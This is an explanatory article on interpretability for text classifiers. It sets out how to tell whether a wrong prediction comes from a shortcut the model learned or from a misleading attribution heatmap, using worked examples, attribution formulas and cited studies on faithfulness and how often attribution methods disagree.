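# Telling a faulty explanation from a shortcut-taking model in text classification

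## The question a misclassified text raises

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative. Suppose a classifier labels the invented film review "I wanted to hate this film and could not" as negative, although the review is positive. A developer who wants to know why will often produce a heatmap, which colours each word by how much it contributed to the prediction. In this heatmap, "hate" has the strongest colour.

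Suppose a model labels the review "I wanted to hate this film and could not" as negative, and the heatmap highlights "hate". The most obvious explanation is that the model relies on that word because most reviews containing it are negative, in which case the heatmap is right. But reviewers also write "I wanted to love this film" before explaining why they did not. The model may therefore have learned to associate "I wanted to" with negative reviews, and may apply that label even where the sentence means the opposite. If that phrase produced the label, the heatmap is wrong, however sensible it looks. A third possibility is that the model ignores "and could not", which reverses the meaning, and classifies the review as if it said only "I wanted to hate this film".

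More than one of these accounts can be true at once. Finding out which ones are requires editing the text, for example by replacing "hate" with another verb, and paying close attention to what each edit changes.

### Classifiers, probabilities and heatmaps

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Software splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model computes a score from these numbers, and a fixed function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With two labels, the usual function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. The model predicts the label with the higher probability.

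The probability is more useful than the label for finding faults. If replacing one word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.97 to 0.60, the word had an effect even though the label stays the same.

An attribution method scores each token's importance to one prediction, and the heatmap displays those scores as colours. Many such methods exist, each with its own formula, and their scores can differ widely. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied four common methods to one film-review sentence and one classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it the lowest, and a third put it in the middle. Either some of those heatmaps misrepresent the model, or the methods measure different things that are all called importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*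 (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, leans towards the second explanation and traces each failure to someone using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. So a developer can misread a heatmap even when its scores are correct.

Much of the research on misleading cues uses a different classification task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences and labels the second as entailed by the first, as contradicting it or as neutral. It outputs a probability for each label, and the three add up to 1. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give examples from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. "She turned to him" is entailed by "Finally she turned back to him", while "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". A third pair is neutral because someone who lives in Carrollton may or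 may not have a house there.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. Most of its examples come from images. In the simplest, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the researchers changed the positions.

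The training pictures did not distinguish the rule the network's makers wanted from the shortcut. A test set arranged the same way could not have shown which rule the network had learned, so high accuracy is weak evidence against a shortcut.

For text, Geirhos and colleagues point to BERT, which could beat chance on a set of natural-language arguments by detecting the word "not". Shortcuts can also span several words. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone means nothing. In a blog post on the same research, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) add that "7 out of 10" can trigger a positive prediction even after someone rewrites the rest of the review as negative. A rule based on "I wanted to" would also be a multi-word shortcut.

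One misclassified review does not show that the model uses a shortcut. A rule like "hate means negative" might label nineteen reviews in twenty correctly and get this one wrong, but a model that had imperfectly learned something much closer to the intended rule could also make this error.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for how the model actually reached it.

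They also imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they would suspect an error when they saw a silly-looking heatmap. Yet its heatmaps would have nothing to do with the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This is strict, but the example review supports it. "Hate" looks like a good reason for the mistake because of what readers expect of a classifier, which is no evidence of how this one works. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. A method that explains one prediction unfaithfully may still be good enough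 on others.

The same reasoning applies to heatmaps that look wrong. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained BERT on skewed data. They took sentences from film reviews and removed every negative one that contained the word "movie". In heatmaps of sentences such as "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the word "movie" then stood out. Because "movie" is not a word of praise, a developer who did not know about the removed sentences might well blame the heatmap. But the model was at fault, as its performance fell to 47.5%, about the level of chance, on test sentences containing the word.

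*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a similar case in image classification. A classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and the explanation named "wetland habitat", which describes the background, not the bird. Most of the herons in the training images were in wetlands, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Running the model on the same jay against a different background would be a more direct test.

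### Reliance on a cue and its display

A cue is any feature of the text that a model might use, such as a word, a phrase or the length. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue, and as little else as possible, changes the output. An explanation may show a cue or omit it whether or not the model relies on it, so there are four cases.

| | The explanation shows the cue | The explanation does not show the cue |
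|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the cue | Correct alarm | Miss |
| The model does not rely on the cue | False alarm | Correct silence |

Each cue in a text is placed in the table separately. If the model relies on "hate" alone, the colour on "hate" is a correct alarm and the pale "I wanted to" is a correct silence. If the model relies on the construction, the same heatmap has a false alarm on "hate" and a miss on "I wanted to". If it relies on both, the heatmap is right about "hate" but misses "I wanted to".

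Suppose the model ignores "and could not" at the end of the review, and the heatmap leaves those words pale. The explanation is faithful on this point, and the error is in the model, which should have used those words.

Whether an explanation "shows" a cue depends on the cutoff for counting a token as highlighted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts the five highest-scoring tokens. Its case study covers question answering where the passage conflicted with what the language model had learned in training. The failures it describes are clear misses, because the model copied the correct answer from the passage but the answer was not among the five tokens. Some of the highlighted tokens were generic words or words from the question. In a nine-word review, though, the same rule would mark more than half the words, so hardly anything could count as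 a miss.

The wrong label does not reveal which case applies, because every cell of the table is compatible with a prediction that differs from the gold label, the one the data set treats as correct. Knowing the training data does not settle the question either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that the odds of the label "contradiction" in MNLI are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it, but that this does not show whether BERT relies on the word. They then rewrote sentences to remove such patterns while keeping the meaning. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 did not meet their test for reliance in either BERT or RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on the same data.

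The heatmap also can't show whether it is accurate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either one from the side effects of altering the input. If someone scrambles the highest-scoring pixels of a picture and the model's score drops, the method may have found the pixels the model relies on, or the model may never have been trained on such a picture. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls it impossible to tell whether an erroneous heatmap comes from the method or from the network. That is true for someone who has only the heatmap and some knowledge of the subject, but not in general. Idahl and colleagues knew how they had doctored their data, and they confirmed the effect on the model without looking at a heatmap.

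### Other causes to rule out first

Sometimes the model is right and the gold label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular data sets for such labels. In one of them, the IMDB test set of 25,000 film reviews, an algorithm flagged 1,310 reviews as suspicious, and five crowd workers judged each one. For 725 reviews, or 2.90% of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. The BERT classifier that Bastings and colleagues trained on IMDB scored 93.5%, so label errors could account for a sizeable share of the 6.5% it got wrong.

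*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found higher rates of wrong labels in four data sets on factual consistency, a task close to NLI that involves judging whether a text agrees with its source. In samples of 160 texts from each, between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. Several large language models voted on each text, and where the vote disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers chose the correct one without seeing either label. When the models favoured a different label with more than 95% confidence, the original was wrong over two thirds of the time. If a model confidently disagrees with a label in data like these, that is a good reason to reread the text.

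Many texts have no clear label. Of the 725 doubtful IMDB reviews, a majority of the workers chose the opposite label for only 173, and they reached no majority on the other 552. The example review is positive because its inventor labeled it that way, and most readers would probably agree, although saying that one didn't hate a film is only weak praise.

A rare word can also cause an error. If a review's correct label depends on "soporific" and that word hardly ever appeared in the training data, the error comes from too few examples of the word, and there may be no misleading rule to find. The example review contains no such word.

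The remaining explanation is chance, since training involves random choices. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) lists the main ones for neural networks: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 runs got 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong. Chance is a poor explanation for those errors, although the researchers concede that some of the pairs have questionable gold labels. On another 2,763 pairs, some runs were right and others wrong, so an error on one of those might not recur in another run.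 Training can be far less stable. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa on one data set had a mean accuracy of 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139.

Two runs can give the example review the same wrong label but rely on different cues, so a heatmap of one is poor evidence about the other. McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some of these runs as using syntax and others as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

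This complicates a result in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025). Separate training runs agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed very little, which the paper treats as evidence against the attribution methods. The methods may well be unreliable, but faithful attributions would also have differed if the runs had learned different rules.

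## What the mathematics of attribution allows a heatmap to show

When two heatmaps of the same trained model disagree, their formulas help show whether the methods measure different quantities or one method is faulty.

### The main methods and their formulas

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i (the list of numbers that represents it), x the whole text, and f(x) the model's score for a label before the sigmoid. For each number in xᵢ, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which f changes when that number changes by a tiny amount.

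The gradient norm condenses these slopes into one number per token. In one version, it is the square root of the sum of their squares:

gradient norm = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

The gradient norm measures how fast f changes when a word's embedding moves slightly in the direction that changes f most. It is never negative, so it can't show whether the word counts for or against the label.

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its slope and adds up the products:

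gradient times input = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If f were linear, replacing the embedding with zeros would lower it by exactly this amount. For a curved f, this is an estimate from the slope at one point. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that people usually want to know the effect of removing a word, and that a gradient is a good substitute only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance between the inputs with and without the word.

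Integrated gradients uses slopes from more than one point. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text, this can be a row of zero vectors or of mask tokens. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text and averages the slopes on the way:

integrated gradient = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

It measures how much of the change in f along this path comes from token i. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

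The other methods use whole words and need no gradients. Leave-one-out takes the score of the full text and subtracts the score of the text without word i:

leave-one-out = f(x) − f(x without i)

LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then finds the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over the copies z, zᵢ is 1 if copy z keeps word i and 0 if not, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. LIME therefore finds the additive formula that best approximates the model on copies of one text with words removed.

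Shapley values come from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the words in the set S are present. Start with an empty text, add the words in some order, and note how much v changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For a text of p words, this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for estimating these values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that certain weighted regressions give the same result, so LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than their names suggest.

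Most of these formulas rely on a word being absent. A developer can replace the word with a fixed placeholder, with values drawn at random from other texts, or with values that suit the remaining words. The last two options give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which the third option gave large scores to features the model ignored. In the example review, "I wanted to hate this film and could not", a model might rely on "hate" alone. "Wanted" could still receive a score, because its presence changes how likely "hate" is to be filled in when that word is removed. For anyone asking which words the model relies on, that score would be a false alarm, even though the calculation is correct.

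### Completeness and saturation

A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the text:

Σ scores = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, meaning that the word scores add up to the difference between the model's score for the text and its score for a baseline. Suppose the review scores 3.5 for "negative" (a probability of 0.97) and the baseline scores 0.5. The word scores must then add up to 3, so a score of 2 for "hate" is two thirds of the total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives a meaning to the size and sign of the scores. The gradient norm has no similar property. But completeness fixes only the total, and the 3 could be divided among the nine words in many ways.

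Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives the change in its value between the two ends. This requires the function to be reasonably smooth. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original 2017 statement of the result was too general, and they give stricter conditions. Some current models don't meet these conditions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changes abruptly along the path, and these jumps alter the output without appearing in any slope. With 200 steps, the scores failed to account for a median of 47% of the change in output. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the figure fell to 17%. The model was a text generator, but developers can also build classifiers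 on such models. Anyone using integrated gradients can easily check completeness by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

Integrated gradients averages slopes to handle saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 by x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0, even though x produced the entire change. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradient of 1, as completeness requires.

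Leave-one-out has the same weakness. Suppose a review has two words of praise, each adding 4 to the score before the sigmoid. One word alone gives a probability of 0.982, and both together give 0.9997. Deleting either word lowers the probability by less than 0.02, so each looks unimportant, but deleting both lowers it to 0.5. The Shapley value of each word, calculated on probabilities, is about 0.25. If either "hate" or "I wanted to" is enough for a classifier to predict "negative" confidently, leave-one-out on probabilities could miss both cues.

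Using the score before the sigmoid solves the problem in this invented case, because each word adds 4 to the score whichever others are present. The choice between score and probability has less effect on plain gradients. With two labels, switching from score to probability multiplies each gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it changes the size of the gradients but not their order. Integrated gradients averages over many points with different values of p, which can change the order. This fits the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, in which the choice made a large difference only for integrated gradients. With three or more labels, as in NLI, even plain gradients can change order, because the probability of one label also depends on the scores of the others.

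### "Not good" in three models

A two-word text is short enough to work out completely. Suppose two sentiment models give these scores for "positive" before the sigmoid:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +2 | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Model A composes the two words, so that "not" reverses "good", and gives "not good" a 0.18 probability of being positive. Model B only adds the two words' scores and wrongly gives the phrase a probability of 0.82.

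The two words can be added in either order. In model A, "good" contributes +2 if it comes first. If it comes second, it moves the score from −0.5 to −1.5, a contribution of −1. Its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. "Not" contributes −0.5 if it comes first and −3.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −2. In model B, the order makes no difference, so "good" has a Shapley value of +2 and "not" has −0.5.

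A heatmap with green for positive and red for negative would therefore show a green "good" and a red "not" for both models. Only the shades would differ, even though model A classifies the phrase correctly and model B does not. A developer looking at model B's mistake would see a sensible heatmap and might conclude that the model had taken the negation into account but given it too little weight.

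For model A, leave-one-out gives "good" the opposite sign from its Shapley value. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so the leave-one-out score of "good" is −1. Both values are correct, because adding "good" makes the text more negative when "not" is already there to reverse it, but more positive on average over the two orders.

The interaction term shows where the difference comes from:

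interaction = v("not good") − v("not") − v("good") + v(empty)

The interaction is −3 in model A and 0 in model B. In model A, "good" contributes +2 on its own. Its Shapley value includes half of the interaction (2 − 1.5 = 0.5), and its leave-one-out score includes all of it (2 − 3 = −1). In model B there is no interaction to divide, so the methods agree. When Shapley values and leave-one-out use the same scores and the same way of removing words, a disagreement between them is evidence that the model does more than add up the contributions of individual words.

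A third model, C, adds up word scores like B but gives "good" +0.5 and "not" −2. Its score for "not good" (−1.5) and its Shapley values are the same as model A's, so the two heatmaps are identical. But deleting "good" raises the score by 1 in model A and lowers it by 0.5 in model C. A reader therefore can't predict the effect of this edit from the heatmap and the prediction alone.

A Shapley value of zero can mislead in the same way. If "good" on its own scored +1 in model A instead of +2, its contributions in the two orders would be +1 and −1, and its Shapley value would be 0. The heatmap would leave "good" uncoloured, even though deleting it would change the score by 1.

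The gradient methods need scores for words partway between "absent" and "present". The simplest formula that matches model A's four scores is f = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, where g and n go from 0 to 1 as "good" and "not" appear. At the full phrase, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3 = −1, the same as leave-one-out. Along the straight path from the empty text to the full phrase, the slope for "good" averages +0.5, the same as the Shapley value. LIME also gives +0.5 if it counts all four texts equally and doesn't penalize large coefficients.

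| Method | A: "good" | A: "not" | B: "good" | B: "not" | C: "good" | C: "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, leave-one-out | −1 | −3.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley, LIME | +0.5 | −2 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |

LIME's additive formula fits models B and C perfectly but misses each of model A's four scores by 0.75. A developer who checks the fit as well as the weights would notice that something in model A is not additive.

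Real networks are more complicated than this formula, and methods that share a row here can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight path between them, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because setting either to 0 removes the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring its answer to the Shapley one is "somewhat subjective".

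### Scoring interactions and phrases

Bastings and colleagues warn that scores for single tokens do not reveal interactions between them. For two words in a longer text, the interaction has the same form as before, but it needs a context S, the other words that stay in place:

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

A nine-word review has 36 pairs of words. If the context for each pair is the rest of the text, covering all the pairs takes 46 runs of the model: one on the full text, nine with one word missing, and 36 with two missing.

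The interaction between two words in a phrase such as "I wanted to" depends on the context in which it is measured. Suppose a model adds 3 to the score for "negative" only when all three words are present. Any two of them have an interaction of 0 when added to an empty text, because the third is missing, but an interaction of 3 when measured in the full review, where the third is present.

The same model shows how an ordinary heatmap can hide a construction even when all its values are correct. Shapley values divide the construction's contribution of 3 equally, so "I", "wanted" and "to" get 1 each, while "hate" gets 1.5 and has the strongest colour. A developer would probably blame "hate", although the construction contributes twice as much. Leave-one-out gives each of the three words 3, because removing any one of them breaks the construction. Removing the whole phrase as one unit also reveals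 the construction, since the score changes by 3.

Phrase scores and interaction scores give different information about negation. The phrase "not good" scores −1.5 as a unit in model A and +1.5 in model B, which shows that B scores the phrase wrongly. It also scores −1.5 in model C, but only because "not" is a very negative word there. The interaction score distinguishes A from C, since it is −3 in A and 0 in C. In the example review, an interaction near zero between "hate" and "and could not" would fit a model that does not use the ending, if deleting the ending also has little effect.

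A large interaction doesn't prove that a model has learned negation. A model that had only memorised "not good" as a negative phrase would produce the same −3, and only tests on other phrases, such as "not dreadful", could reveal the difference.

Interactions also depend on the scale. Model B has no interaction before the sigmoid, but it has one of 0.06 on probabilities. In the review with two words of praise, the model adds the words' contributions exactly, yet their interaction on probabilities is −0.46, not far from the −0.58 of model A's real negation. This happens because the sigmoid leaves little room for the second word to raise the probability. An interaction on probabilities can therefore appear even when the model only adds words up, so it is safer to use the score before the sigmoid.

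### The impossibility theorem

Models A and C have the same heatmap but respond differently to an edit. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist very widely. One of their motivating cases is a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

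In the theorem, a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a given input. For example, the output may rise or fall as a feature increases, or it may respond to the feature or ignore it. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies any rule to them, possibly one that involves chance. The quality of the rule is its worst performance. Specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that fit one description, and sensitivity is the same for the other. The theorem states that

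specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means in the paper. This limits what a user can guarantee across all the models allowed, but it does not mean that heatmaps of actual models are wrong half the time.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition.

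For a model f with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose two models both have f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1. Between 0.8 and 1.2, one rises with a slope of 1 and the other falls with a slope of −1, and each is a straight line from 0 to 0.8. Both models get a score of 0, so a user who relies on the score must treat them alike. If the user answers "rising" with probability q, the answer is right for the rising model with probability q and for the falling one with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the user's worst-case probabilities of being right about rising and falling models cannot add up to more than 1.

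The full proof also allows the baseline to be a collection of inputs. Completeness then means subtracting the average output over that collection. Changing the slope of the outer lines can give this average any value, so for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. By linearity, the construction extends to many features, treated one at a time.

This is a worst case, and trained networks might avoid it. The paper gives two pieces of evidence that the problem is more common. The first is a very simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, where the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time for suitable baselines. The second is a set of experiments with ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image data sets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close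 to random guessing in almost all of these experiments, while plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

The theorem must be applied to text with care because it assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. Embedding values vary continuously, but a small change to them usually doesn't produce a real word, and developers edit words. A word that is either present or absent has only two values. If such a word is the only feature, a complete score is exactly the effect of deleting it, so the argument above doesn't apply. The problem returns when there are several words, as models A and C show, but it then comes from the interaction between words, not from the shape of a curve.

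The theorem shows how little a user can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a later paper, misdescribes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Nguyen correctly argues that integrated gradients falls outside the theorem on the mixture-of-experts model, where it is not complete, but losing completeness is no evidence that the scores have become more reliable.

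The theorem leaves room for methods that lack one of the two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always tell whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. It also leaves room for running the model directly. If the output cannot change more than L times as fast as the feature, n random queries within a distance δ detect a response of size ε with a sensitivity of

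1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92% for a single feature. For ten features that vary together, the researchers put the cost of exceeding 90% at roughly 20,000 queries, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. For deletions in a short text the numbers are manageable, as a nine-word review has only 512 possible subsets of words. Replacements are far more numerous, so the developer has to decide which ones are worth testing.

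According to a newer theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. ("Complete" here describes the ranking, not whether scores add up.) The theorem relies on the Rashomon property, which broadly means that equally good models can use different features. If "I wanted to" and "hate" nearly always occurred together and two training runs relied on different ones, a ranking that always put the same one first would be unfaithful to one of the runs. The paper gives a proof a few lines long, checked with Lean, a proof-checking program, but this check does not show that a particular set of classifiers has the Rashomon property. The theorem also does not rule out a faithful ranking for one trained model, which is usually what a developer investigating a misclassified review wants.

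### Differences of definition and errors

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, since this amounts to asking which properties one prefers. This argument no longer applies once someone states a specific question. For example, whether deleting "good" raises or lowers model A's score has one right answer, which leave-one-out gives and the sign of the Shapley value does not. The Shapley value is still correct as an average over orders, but a developer would be wrong to read it as the effect of a deletion.

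Several common disagreements between heatmaps come from differences in definition. The heatmaps may use different baselines, explain the model's score rather than its probability, use signed or unsigned attributions, or divide up interactions between words differently. More computing power would not remove these disagreements. A developer can only find out which definition each heatmap uses and choose the one that fits the question.

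Calculation errors, by contrast, shrink or disappear with more computation. If two runs of LIME on the same text give different scores, the cause is the random choice of copies, and using more copies should make the scores more similar. If the scores from integrated gradients do not add up to the change in output, using more steps may fix this. When it does not, as with the mixture-of-experts model, completeness fails and the scores cannot be read as shares of that change.

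Some methods score words differently in two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. If the heatmaps are meant to show which words the prediction relies on, at least one must be wrong, because the two networks respond identically to every edit. Both could be right if they are meant to show how the computation runs inside each network.

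A correctly calculated attribution can also depend on the model's scores for texts that nobody would write. Deleting "hate" from the example review leaves "I wanted to this film and could not", and Shapley values require scores for fragments such as "wanted film not". Madsen and colleagues argue that such scores are meaningful only if the model encountered similar gaps in training. They propose training the model on texts with masked words, so that a mask becomes an ordinary sign of missing information. They work for Guide Labs, which built a language model on this principle, so they have an interest in the argument, but the problem applies to any classifier trained only on whole sentences. Even if two attribution methods agree perfectly on such a classifier, both may be describing how it responds to broken text.

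## Heatmaps and deletion scores on ordinary classifiers

Nobody knows in advance which cues an ordinary classifier relies on. A developer can study its errors, compare heatmaps from several methods, or delete the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes. The results are evidence about the model, but the developer has no known answer to check them against.

### Errors that several classifiers share

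In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected sentences that four classifiers all got wrong. They trained three neural networks, including BERT, and a bag-of-words model on each of six English data sets, with sentences from news articles, hotel and film reviews, tweets and other sources. They found 1,113 such sentences in the test data, but the gold label was wrong in 277 of these, about a quarter. That left 836 genuine errors, or 11.7% of all the test sentences.

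Barnes and colleagues tagged the sentences for 18 phenomena, and a sentence could have several tags. Mixed sentiment appeared in 185 sentences, idioms in 132, negation in 97, and sarcasm or irony in 58. One sarcastic sentence reads "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna." A heatmap with the strongest colour on "great" could well be faithful, because a model that treats "great" as praise would mistake the sentence for a positive one.

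A sentence tagged as containing a negation may be misclassified because of something else, such as an idiom. Barnes and colleagues compared correctly and incorrectly classified sentences that contained negations. The average distance between the negation and the sentiment word was similar, at 2.5 words in the correctly classified sentences and 2.7 in the misclassified ones. But the negation had no bearing on the sentiment in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. They suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. A model that did so would be wrong exactly when the negation mattered, which is roughly the pattern they found.

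This makes it more plausible that a classifier ignores "and could not" in "I wanted to hate this film and could not", but it doesn't show that a particular classifier does. A model that handled "not good" correctly but failed on longer constructions could produce similar percentages.

More detailed training data changed some of these errors. Barnes and colleagues trained BERT once on 8,544 labelled sentences from film reviews and once on 155,019 labelled phrases from the same source. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% on the difficult sentences with negation, but fell from 20.8% to 18.8% on the sarcastic ones. The gain for negation is probably smaller than it looks. Many of the difficult sentences came from the same film reviews, and these were included only if the first model had got them wrong, so the second model could not do worse on them.

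### How much heatmaps disagree

Barnes and colleagues did not produce heatmaps, and what they saw would have depended on the method they chose. In the "eastwood" example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm gave the name the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and gradient times input and LIME both put it last. Bastings and colleagues imagine a developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label. The four heatmaps would leave this developer unsure whether the example supports the suspicion.

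The heatmaps may disagree partly because they define importance differently. If the name counted strongly against the predicted label, it could have both the largest gradient norm, which is never negative, and the lowest signed score without either heatmap being wrong. That would not explain the middling score from integrated gradients. Replacing "eastwood" with another actor's name would be a more direct test.

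Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured disagreement on 500 texts from each of five data sets. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same words. For every pair of words, one checks whether both heatmaps put the same word first:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows average results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The last column converts τ into the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, assuming no ties.

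| Methods compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 64% |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 53% |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 52% |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 75% |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 73% |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT ranked the words of a sentence in almost unrelated orders. On the longer IMDB reviews, even LIME and integrated gradients had an agreement score of only 0.11. Agreement was generally higher for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

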